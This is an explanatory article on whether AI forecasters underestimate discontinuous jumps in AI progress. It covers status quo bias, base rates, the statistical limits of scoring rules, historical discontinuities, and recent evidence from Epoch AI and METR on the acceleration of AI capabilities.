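# Do AI forecasters underestimate sudden jumps in AI progress?

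## What status quo bias in a forecast is

Status quo bias in a forecast means giving too little probability to a departure from the present state or trend. An AI forecaster is a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude), usually with search tools and a fixed procedure, that gives probabilities or ranges for future events. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that these systems now equal or beat superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, on ordinary questions such as who will win an election. He adds that both kinds of forecaster have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year, and that some experts doubt this is a problem. Status quo bias is one suspected cause of these underestimates.

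Suppose a government planner asks an AI forecaster how capable AI will be in two years. Suppose also that the best AI system's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, rose from 10% to 20% over the past year. The forecast could be too low for several reasons. The forecaster might start from an old score, because its training data contain little or nothing from after a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. It might compare AI with technologies that advanced more slowly. It might assume last year's gain will repeat when progress has already sped up. Or it might predict the most likely outcome correctly but still give a jump almost no chance.

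In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), several models forecast future benchmark scores, and GPT-5.4 gave the most optimistic numbers. It forecast that the top score with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many disciplines, would rise from 64.7% to 82% by October 2027. A planner can't tell whether 82% is too low without knowing something about how the model arrived at it.

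### From question to probability

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a forecast of whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecaster, a product of the company FutureSearch, used three subagents (helper copies of the model) to read websites. After five minutes and $8, it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. Its explanation relied on fifty years of failed vaccine work and described the target as extremely hard to reach "without transformative AI acceleration". The explanation therefore sets aside the kind of change that someone planning for AI would most want to know about.

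Most of these systems imitate a human routine of finding out how often this sort of thing happens, then adjusting. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)*, a 2012 post by a participant in a US forecasting tournament, gives the example of predicting how far the United Nations food price index would move in one month. In roughly a year of monthly figures, the index had moved by 3% or more four times, so the base rate of a big move was about one in three. The forecaster then shifted ten percentage points from "down" to "up" because of reports of drought.

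The right reference class is much less obvious for the invented benchmark. It could be every AI benchmark that ever stood at 20%, or only those from the last two years, and the two sets might give very different base rates.

An AI forecaster gets this routine from its prompt, the written instructions that come with each question. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested a prompt with instructions to consider the historical frequency of similar events first. It improved the accuracy of models from 2024 only slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. Other prompts favour the present state outright. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran 65 bots in a spring 2026 tournament on a single prompt, which includes a reminder that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". Bosse, Mühlbacher and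 colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, use the same advice but add an instruction to consider whether the current trend is worth extrapolating.

Some lean toward the status quo is deliberate, and it usually helps on short-term questions about the news. Of the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues generated, only 29% resolved "yes". *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) raises the worry that such habits, learned on short-term questions, may mislead forecasters over longer periods.

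The last steps combine several attempts. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several agents search independently and each gives a probability. A supervisor agent then looks for disagreements among them, runs further searches to settle these, and produces one probability. The designers used several agents because single runs are unstable. An agent may miss a key fact or anchor on a wrong base rate, which means staying too close to a number it saw first.

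A statistical correction follows, because language models hedge toward 50%. Where the true probability is 85%, a model may give 60%. The correction moves probabilities away from 50%. If it raised the odds to the power 1.5, for instance, a forecast of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) would become odds of 1 to 27, or just under 4%. Hedging would make the probability of an unlikely jump too high, which is the opposite of status quo bias. The correction lowers that probability whether or not it was too high on the question at hand.

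The Brier score and calibration both measure how good the resulting probabilities are. The Brier score is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% on each of a hundred questions, about ten of those events should happen.

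### Three meanings of one term

The term "status quo bias" comes from research on choice. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave questionnaires to 486 economics students. One problem asked students to choose among four investments for an inherited sum of money. In another version, the inheritance was already largely in one of the four, and students could keep it there or switch at no significant cost. Across such problems, students picked an option more often when it was the existing one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser illustrate the size of the effect with a hypothetical election in which a candidate who would get half the vote against a fellow newcomer would get 59% as the incumbent. They found the same tendency in Harvard employees' choices of health plans.

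People in these experiments can show status quo bias without making a wrong prediction. A student who keeps the inherited shares may know the shares' prospects exactly. A planner can also show this bias by believing a forecast of fast progress but leaving last year's plan in place, and a better forecast would not correct it. Experiments on choice also provide little evidence about AI forecasters. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites one study in which language models on average preferred change and another in which they preferred the status quo.

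The other two meanings concern prediction. A persistence forecast assumes that the latest value will not change, so for the invented benchmark it gives 20% in two years. Such a forecast can be hard to beat. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), language models predicted how other models' scores would change during training. Across eight data sources, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 improved on repeating the last value.

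Trend extrapolation assumes that the recent rate of change will continue. The benchmark gained ten points last year, so it will stand at 30% in one year and 40% in two. Even this involves a choice, because the score also doubled last year, and two more doublings would bring it to 80%. (A third would bring it to 160%, which no test allows.)

The two kinds of forecast can contradict each other. On whether the benchmark will pass 35% within two years, persistence gives "no" and the ten-point trend gives "yes". Advice to favour the status quo could mean favouring either the present level or the present pace. *Raising the forecasting waterline* describes a 2012 question on whether the count of registered Syrian refugees would pass 250,000 before April 2013. The count was growing by one or two thousand a day, which made "yes" nearly certain even without a jump, yet several of the author's team-mates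 put the chance at only 75%. The count passed 250,000 six months before the deadline.

Trend extrapolation assumes continuity, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. A forecast that allows for a breakthrough has to add one explicitly. Suppose the planner's forecaster expects 40% in two years and sees an 80% chance of a value between 30% and 50%. A second forecaster starts from the same trend but adds a 15% chance of a discontinuity, a sudden gain worth several years of progress at the earlier rate. In this example, the gain is 30 points, or three years of progress. With bell-shaped errors around each value, the forecasts compare as follows.

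| Forecast | Score in two years | Chance of 60% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 20% | almost none |
| Trend extrapolation | about 40% | about 0.5% |
| Trend with a possible jump | about 40%, or about 70% after a jump | about 14% |

Allowing for the jump raises the median by less than two points, so a planner who asks only for a best guess would get nearly the same answer from both forecasters. But it raises the chance of a score above 60% from one in two hundred to one in seven.

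Language models can read announcements and news reports that may bear on a trend before any effect appears in the data. This is probably their advantage over simply extending a trend line, and the most likely way for an AI forecaster to anticipate a jump. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that current evidence does not show language models extending number series more accurately than specialised statistical models.

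### Three ways to arrive at 70%

Suppose that after two years the benchmark stands at 70%, 30 points above the trend forecast. At least three different histories could have led to that result, so the error alone doesn't show that the forecaster missed a jump.

In one case, the score kept climbing ten points a year, except in a single month when a new method added 30 points. This is a true discontinuity, which can't be predicted by extending the trend line.

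In another scenario, the pace rose to 25 points a year, taking the score from 20% to 45% and then to 70%, with no sudden jump in any one month. The first year's result was already well above the 30% that the trend implied, and a forecaster who updated then would have corrected most of the error. AI progress as a whole seems to have sped up in a similar but milder way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which merges many benchmarks into one scale of capability, found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that his own "continuation of trend" figures for the end of 2026, published in March 2025, underestimated the pace of progress.

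In the last history, the system's underlying ability improves at a steady pace. Suppose each problem on the benchmark has ten steps, and the system scores only if it gets all ten right. A score of 10% then corresponds to a success rate of about 79% per step, and 20% to about 85%. If the rate per step keeps rising by the same 5.7 points a year, the score goes to 38% and then 70% over the next two years. The score rises this sharply because a problem with nine correct steps out of ten earns no credit. Someone who tracked the success rate per step could have predicted the 70% with an ordinary trend line. Yes-or-no questions have a similar effect, since the answer to "Has any system passed 50%?" changes on a single day, however gradual the climb.

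These cases need different corrections, so anyone who claims that forecasters miss jumps has to specify which kind they mean. How often AI progress has been abrupt in the strict sense is an empirical question.

### What would count as evidence of bias

A single missed event is weak evidence of bias. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. He cites the figure as an example of how they underestimate AI progress. When an event happens after a 5% forecast, that does count against the forecast, because the event would have been ten times as likely if its true chance were 50%. But one in twenty of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 5% should happen, and people remember those better than the ones that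 don't. Bosse and colleagues note that each question has only one outcome, so it takes many questions to tell a good forecast of 70% from a poor one of 60%.

Repeated errors in the same direction are better evidence of bias. If a forecaster's median is unbiased, the outcome should land above it about half the time. On twenty independent questions, fifteen or more outcomes would land above the median by luck only about 2% of the time. But twenty benchmarks in the same year may all rise because of one new training method, in which case they are not independent and are closer to one observation than to twenty.

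A forecaster can also have an accurate median but tails that are too thin, giving extreme outcomes too little probability. Counting how often results fall outside the stated range tests for this. If a 90% range leaves equal chances above and below, about five results in a hundred should land above it. If twenty do, and few land below, the forecaster is underrating upward surprises. If misses are equally common on both sides, the ranges are too narrow in both directions. This test also needs many cases. Under the plain trend forecast, probably none of fifty independent benchmarks like the invented one would reach 60% within two years, compared with about seven under the forecast with a possible jump. With only five benchmarks, the two forecasts would be hard to tell apart.

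Waiting two years for each answer is slow, so researchers often run a backtest, which scores a model on questions about past events that happened after its knowledge cutoff. The model's search tool must not leak the results. Alur and colleagues give the example of a harmless-looking search for an analysis of Google's share price, which can return an article that reveals what the price later did. Such a leak would hide status quo bias, because a model can easily assign a high probability to a jump that its search results already report.

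## Why base rates and trend lines can miss jumps, and why scores may not show it

A forecaster can know that jumps happen and still be right to leave them out of its best guess. A simple model shows that this depends on how often jumps occur and how far ahead the forecaster is predicting.

Suppose AI normally makes one year of progress per year, measured at the recent pace, and each year has a 10% chance of a jump that adds three more years of progress. These figures are only illustrative, since the real frequency of jumps has to come from historical data. Each year then has a 90% chance of one year of progress and a 10% chance of four. The median is one year, which includes no jump, while the mean is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 years.

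A forecaster who has to give a median should therefore answer "one year". That answer will be exactly right nine times out of ten and three years too low the tenth time. Since every miss is too low, a correct forecast can look like status quo bias.

Over longer periods, a jump becomes more likely than not. The chance of at least one jump in n years is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 41% for five years and 52% for seven. At seven years, the correct median is ten years of progress, because it now includes a jump.

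| Years ahead | Chance of at least one jump | Forecast without jumps | Correct median | Correct mean | Correct 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 3 | 27% | 3 | 3 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 5 | 41% | 5 | 5 | 6.5 | 11 |
| 7 | 52% | 7 | 10 | 9.1 | 13 |
| 10 | 65% | 10 | 13 | 13 | 19 |

In this model, when a forecast looks up to six years ahead, a median without a jump doesn't prove bias. That limit would be thirteen years if the yearly chance of a jump were 5%, and three years if it were 20%. The top of the forecast range is better evidence of bias. For a one-year forecast, the correct 95th percentile (the value that progress has at most a 5% chance of exceeding) is four years of progress, so a forecaster who puts it near one year has left jumps out.

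Planners often want a date instead of an amount. If a milestone needs ten years of progress at the recent pace, a forecaster who ignores jumps will expect it in year ten, but in the model it is more likely than not to arrive by year seven. For a milestone that needs only four years of progress, the median date is year four with or without jumps.

Whether ignoring jumps looks like a mistake also depends on the score. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that absolute error favours the median and squared error favours the mean. Over one year, a forecaster who ignores jumps and answers 1 has an average absolute error of 0.30, compared with 0.54 for an answer of 1.3. On average squared error, the forecaster who ignores jumps does worse, at 0.90 compared with 0.81. This gap grows with the square of the horizon, from 0.09 at one year to 2.25 at five years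 and 9 at ten.

A trend line can include past jumps. If each year has a 10% chance of a jump that adds three extra years of progress, a decade with one jump contains thirteen years of progress, and a line through it rises by 1.3 years of progress per year. This matches the long-run mean, although it spreads the jump evenly over the decade. But a five-year stretch has a 59% chance of containing no jump, which makes the line too flat. If it does contain a jump, the line rises by at least 1.6 years of progress per year, which is too steep. Someone who always fits a line to the last five years will therefore forecast too low more often than too high.

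### How many questions it takes to notice

Forecasters who ignore rare events can score better for a long time than those who account for them. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year, which takes an average of fifty years to occur. Until it does, forecasters who give it a probability of zero outscore those who give the correct 2%.

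A milder error has a similar effect. Suppose one forecaster gives every possible jump a 2% chance when the true chance is 10%, and another gives the correct 10%. Their Brier scores (lower is better) compare as follows.

| | No jump (90% of questions) | Jump (10% of questions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 2% | 0.0004 | 0.9604 | 0.0964 |
| Forecast of 10% | 0.0100 | 0.8100 | 0.0900 |
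| Loss from giving 2% | −0.0096 | 0.1504 | 0.0064 |

The forecaster who gives 2% scores better on nine questions out of ten. The average loss of 0.0064 is the square of the 0.08 error.

Luck can easily hide a loss this small. The two possible values in the bottom row are 0.16 apart and have chances of 10% and 90%, so their standard deviation is 0.16 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.048. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives general formulas for comparing two forecasters, which yield the same figures.

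Averaging over N independent questions divides the standard deviation by the square root of N. A common standard for calling a difference real is two standard errors, so N must satisfy 0.0064 = 2 × 0.048/√N, which gives √N = 15, or 225 questions. Even with that many, the observed difference would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about 440 questions. With only twenty questions, the forecaster who gives 2% has a 39% chance of scoring better than the correct one, because this happens whenever there is at most one jump.

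Few contests have that many questions on any subject. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), which tested whether language models forecast better after deliberation, used 202 questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters. With that many questions, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.20 standard deviations. The error on jumps is only 0.13 standard deviations (0.0064/0.048), so 202 questions would probably have been too few to detect it even if all of them had been about jumps. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which examines shared errors among AI forecasters, used 179 questions in one of its tests and had a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it observed. It would have needed about 500 questions for an 80% chance.

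Questions about jumps are also only a small part of a real tournament. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the gap between a naive baseline and Metaculus's professional forecasters at about 0.13 Brier points. The loss of 0.0064 is about a twentieth of that gap. If one question in ten is about a jump, the loss averaged over all questions is about 0.0006.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show how an average Brier score can undervalue skill on rare events. They imagine a test with fifty coin-flip questions and fifty about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips averages about 0.125. A forecaster who has no insight into the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin flips gets a better (lower) average of about 0.10.

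The logarithmic score helps somewhat. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. MacKay explains that it penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, whereas the Brier score penalises errors of the same size equally. Forecasting 2% when the true probability is 10% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0064, as does forecasting 42% when the true probability is 50%. The same two errors worsen the expected logarithmic score by 0.084 and 0.013 respectively. Using the logarithmic score would cut the 225 questions to about 145.

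### Why questions about AI count for less

All these counts assume independent questions, but one new training method can raise many AI scores at once. Suppose that one jump raises the chance of another in the same year from 10% to 19%, which is a correlation of 0.1. N such questions then provide as much information as N/(1 + 0.1 × (N − 1)) independent ones. For 225 questions about a single year, that is fewer than ten. Writing more questions about that year barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent questions can never exceed ten. It would take more than twenty-two years to collect the equivalent of 225 independent questions.

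Bosse and colleagues tried to limit such overlap by generating questions on many subjects, but AI progress was not one of the twelve main topics.

Shared causes also affect which forecaster ranks highest. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who wants to win a contest about US politics in 2025 and has to answer before the 2024 presidential election. The best strategy may be to treat one candidate's victory as certain and base every answer on it, which produces an excellent score half the time. A forecaster who assumed "no jump this year" on every AI question would be making a similar bet, but in the simple model it would succeed nine years out of ten. A single year's leaderboard could therefore favour forecasters who ignore jumps.

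### Steady progress that looks like a jump

Some apparent jumps come from the scale a forecaster uses to plot the trend. Benchmark scores run from 0% to 100%, and a one-point gain doesn't mean the same thing everywhere on that range. A common alternative is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of problems a system solves to problems it fails.

| Rise in score | Odds before | Odds after | Odds multiplied by | Rise in log-odds |
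|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 0.020 | 0.042 | 2.04 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.111 | 0.250 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| 50% to 69% | 1.000 | 2.226 | 2.23 | 0.80 |

On this scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is nearly as large as one from 10% to 20%, although it looks tiny on an ordinary chart.

If the odds of success on a benchmark multiply by 2.25 every year, a score of about 1% will rise to 2.1%, 4.7%, 10%, 20%, 36% and 56% over the next six years. A forecaster who sees only the first three values and extends the latest gain in a straight line will expect about 15% four years later, when the actual score will be 56%. This would look like a dramatic jump, but a straight line on the log-odds scale would have predicted it.

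The invented benchmark from the previous section rose from 10% to 20% in a year. Extrapolating in log-odds gives 36% after one more year and 56% after two. Adding ten points a year gives 30% and 40%, and the earlier explanation in terms of ten-step problems gave 38% and 70%. Log-odds is therefore only one of several reasonable scales, and their forecasts can differ considerably two years out.

A benchmark usually has a few easy problems, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones, so if ability rises steadily, the score climbs slowly, speeds up and slows down again near the top. The argument for using log-odds is that they turn this curve into a nearly straight line. But the method is unreliable when scores are very low. On a test with 100 problems, a rise from 2% to 4% means two more correct answers, which could easily be luck. The method also fails near the top if some problems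 have wrong answers in the key, because the score will then stall below 100%.

Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* points out that moving a forecast from 50% to 55% is a small update, while moving it from 94.5% to 99.5% is a huge increase in confidence. In log-odds, giving 2% to a jump with a true chance of 10% is as large an error as giving 50% to an event with a true chance of 84%. But the Brier score penalises the error on the jump only about a nineteenth as much.

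### Forecasting whether, and forecasting how much

A yes/no question about a jump also leaves out its size. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, wrote *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). They distinguish yes/no predictions, which they call "binaries", from situations where the gain or loss can take many values. They argue that most real-world risks are of the second kind, and that people often confuse the two. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, which reprints the opening of their paper, gives a historical example: a few observers in the early twentieth century foresaw a war between Europe's great powers, but almost nobody foresaw that it would kill twenty million people.

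In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) calculates the expected impact of outcomes beyond a threshold as the chance of passing the threshold times the average size of the outcomes that do. For bell-shaped distributions, that average is only slightly above a high threshold, but it can be many times higher for fat-tailed distributions, in which very large outcomes are much more common.

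Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a jump in AI progress worth at least three years of ordinary progress. If doubling the size of a jump makes it eight times rarer, the average jump is worth 4.5 years. If doubling the size makes it only about three times rarer, the average is around nine years. The correct answer to a yes/no question about whether a jump will occur is 10% in both cases, although the expected extra progress is twice as large in the second.

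Taleb also shows that a correct forecast can lead to ruin. In his example, an investment gains when a price moves by less than one unit in a day and loses when it moves by more, with losses that grow faster than the size of the move. Over seven days, the investment gains 2 in total if the price moves by one unit on five days and not at all on the other two. It loses 18 if the price moves by five units on one day and not at all on the other six. The average daily move is 0.71 units in both cases, so a forecast of "less than one on average" is correct either way.

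In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) answer Taleb's criticism of forecasting tournaments by saying that the tournaments were never meant to measure extreme risks. The organisers wanted to improve intelligence analysts' probabilities on questions with quick answers, and they deliberately chose events that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the benefit of their methods probably falls toward zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly. This makes a good tournament record weaker evidence of skill at forecasting jumps, since a jump with a chance of a few per cent lies outside the range the questions covered.

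Their stronger point is that precautions also depend on probabilities, even when nobody states them. No government can prepare for every possible disaster, so it has to judge which ones are likely enough to prepare for. They ask what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if his estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) reply in *The Probability Conflation* that skill at estimating the chance of passing a threshold gives no information about the size of the impact beyond it. The chance can even fall as the impact grows, because a more skewed distribution may have fewer outcomes past the threshold but much larger ones. They doubt that refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision.

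Taleb is right that a probability alone can't show how large a jump would be, but it is still useful. For any given distribution of sizes, a forecaster who gives 2% instead of 10% underestimates the expected impact fivefold. A planner would need to know about that gap, which is much bigger than the one between 15% and 17%.

One remedy is to replace the single question about a jump with several about its size. A planner could ask for the chances of at least one, three and ten extra years of progress. Lerch and colleagues describe a score that covers every possible threshold by adding up the Brier scores for each. Taleb objects that a finite set of yes/no bets can't reproduce an open-ended risk. His objection hardly matters for a benchmark, where the score can't exceed 100%, but the economic or military effects of a jump have no such limit.

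### Do good scoring rules solve the problem?

Supporters of forecasting can also point out that under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier or logarithmic score, forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probabilities they actually believe, even for unlikely outcomes. In the example with 2% and 10%, the correct forecaster does have the better expected score, but that advantage may take hundreds of questions to show up.

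Even unlimited data might not be enough to evaluate forecasts of the most extreme outcomes. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that proper scores can fail to detect arbitrarily large differences in the far tails. For example, mixing one part in a million of a fat-tailed forecast into a bell-shaped one hardly changes the expected score, even though the fat-tailed part now determines the probabilities of the most extreme outcomes. This matters for catastrophes without a known upper limit. Scores can still distinguish a 2% chance from a 10% chance if there are enough questions, but such questions are scarce.

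A fair test of forecasters must include predicted jumps that didn't happen, so we can't get around that shortage by looking only at jumps that did happen and asking who predicted them. Lerch and colleagues show the problem in a simulation that compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to every ideal forecast, when actual outcomes typically varied by about 1. Over all outcomes, the average error was 0.64 for the ideal forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35. A list of AI breakthroughs would likewise favour people who predict a breakthrough every year.

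Some proper scores give extra weight to high values without this flaw, because they weight a range of possible values instead of selecting the cases that turned out high. The ideal forecaster ranked first again under these scores in the simulation. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers a similar solution for single-number forecasts. However, Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at detecting a difference from a limited number of cases.

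### Which past cases to count

Base rates can account for jumps, because jumps have base rates too, such as the 10% in the simple model. To estimate the real rate, a forecaster first has to choose a reference class. A prompt that tells a language model to start from how often similar events happen leaves that choice to the language model.

*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* illustrates the problem through the example of someone considering founding a startup, who could reasonably start from the success rate of startups, of all new businesses, or of startups founded by friends.

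The broadest base rate for jumps in AI comes from new technologies in general. This group includes many cases, so one unusual invention can't distort the result. But many of these technologies involved building physical things, such as ships or bridges, which takes time however good the idea is. Software is closer to AI because an improvement can spread to every copy within days, but most software has no long-running measure of ability that would show a jump.

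AI since 2012, when deep neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, is the closest match but covers very few years. If none of the last fourteen had brought a jump, that would be weak evidence that jumps are rare. Even if the chance of a jump were 10% each year, there would be a 23% chance of seeing none. The estimate also depends on whether 2012 is counted, since people start there because of that year's breakthrough. If that were the only jump, counting it would raise the estimate from zero in fourteen years to one in fifteen, or about 7% a year.

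Suppose the three classes put the yearly chance of a jump at 1% for new technologies, 5% for software and 15% for recent AI. These figures are invented, but a spread this wide is plausible. Over seven years, the chances of at least one jump would be 7%, 30% and 68%. The median forecast would include a jump only with the recent AI figure. Two careful forecasters could therefore disagree about whether to expect a jump just because they counted different cases.

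A forecaster who can't decide between the classes can weight them equally, which makes the chance of a jump in the first year 7%. If a jump occurs, the recent AI class deserves more weight, because a jump was fifteen times as likely under that class as under new technologies. The weights become 5% for new technologies, 24% for software and 71% for recent AI, and the chance of a jump the following year rises to 12%. A forecaster who had used only new technologies would still put the chance at about 1%.

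## How abrupt AI progress has been

The last example used invented figures for how often jumps occur, but real figures exist for technology in general. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, spent years looking for cases in which a technology suddenly moved far ahead of its past trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 37 trends, including ship size, bridge length and the power of explosives.

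To measure a jump, the researchers extended each past trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and calculated how many years it would have taken to reach the new value at the old pace. In 1945, for instance, the fastest way to carry a weapon across the Atlantic was a plane flying at 288 knots. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, flew at about 10,000 knots, which AI Impacts (2015) counts as a jump of about 500 years.

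Ten events were clear jumps outside the trend, each equal to more than a century of earlier progress. They include the first nuclear weapons and the first two transatlantic telegraph cables. Five other clear jumps were each equal to between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events also appeared to be jumps of ten years or more, but their trends were too noisy or too short to be sure. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a clear jump of more than a century, and such jumps made up about 14% of all progress.

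These figures are probably too high for a typical technology, because the researchers were looking for jumps. Discover Magazine reported that they offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. Grace therefore treats the share of trends with a large jump, 32%, as an upper bound at best. The size of a jump also depends on the curve used for the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. But warships had been growing at an ever faster rate, and a curve that allows for this reduces the lead to 11 or 13 years.

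For AI, the study has the opposite problem, because it excludes any jump of less than ten years' progress. Neither of its two AI trends contained a substantial jump by that standard. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out. AlexNet, the neural network behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, was a few years ahead of a very short trend. A jump of a few years would matter a great deal to a government planning two years ahead.

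Grace observed that the pace of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 trends, and that in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. So after a jump, a forecaster should expect faster progress rather than a return to the old pace.

Some jumps were foreseeable. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, close to the speed of an ocean liner, but it could not cross an ocean. Planes then gained speed and range until they could cross the Atlantic in 1919, and the record speed for a crossing roughly quadrupled at once. That jump equaled centuries of progress at the record's previous rate, but someone tracking the speed and range of planes could have seen it coming.

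### AI on a single scale

A jump in AI is hard to measure on any one benchmark, because new models soon reach the top of it. The research group Epoch AI therefore merges many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the method, which assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. The number α sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model 0.55 units better scores 75%. The researchers found the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Nothing in the formula mentions time, so any trend in C comes from the scores.

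Among leading models, capability rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. The likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of the first, o1-mini, came out in September 2024 and scored 0.35 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best earlier model in the paper's list. That gain equaled a year of progress at the old pace but came in less than three months, which put AI about nine months ahead of the old trend.

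The paper's forecast from September 2024 was only slightly too low over the following year, even though the researchers had picked a date just before reasoning models appeared, close to a worst case for extrapolating a trend. But the error would have grown with time. A forecaster who kept to the slower pace of 0.35 units a year would have been 0.34 units too low after one year and 1.0 too low after three. The three-year gap equals about eighteen months of progress at the new pace.

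A measured change of pace can also be noise. When the researchers simulated data with no acceleration, their method still detected one 38% of the time. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would multiply the odds that the acceleration was real by only 2.6 (1/0.38). The factor of 1.95 also falls just short of the threshold of 2 they had set.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later models. On three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning line started slightly higher and rose two to three times as fast, which means there was a small jump as well as an acceleration. The fourth measure, a coding test that allowed only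 five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. Such tasks are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, so progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

In November 2026 the index rose above even the faster trend. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, beating the previous record of 169, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it days later. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point step equals about four months of progress. That is well short of a discontinuity, which here means a jump equal to several years of progress.

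### The pace at Anthropic

Public scores leave out models that companies have not released. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got access to some information about unreleased models during eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's own version of the index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

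The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR also tentatively guessed that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

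Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored well above the trend, but whether the company's progress sped up or jumped once is disputed. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, lists four possible explanations. One is that the score was a fluke or Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. Another is that Anthropic used an unusually large amount of computing power, which would bring later progress forward without raising the long-run pace. A third is that models are learning general skills that make further gains easier. The fourth, which Todd doubted at the time, is that AI is making researchers so productive that each advance speeds up the next.

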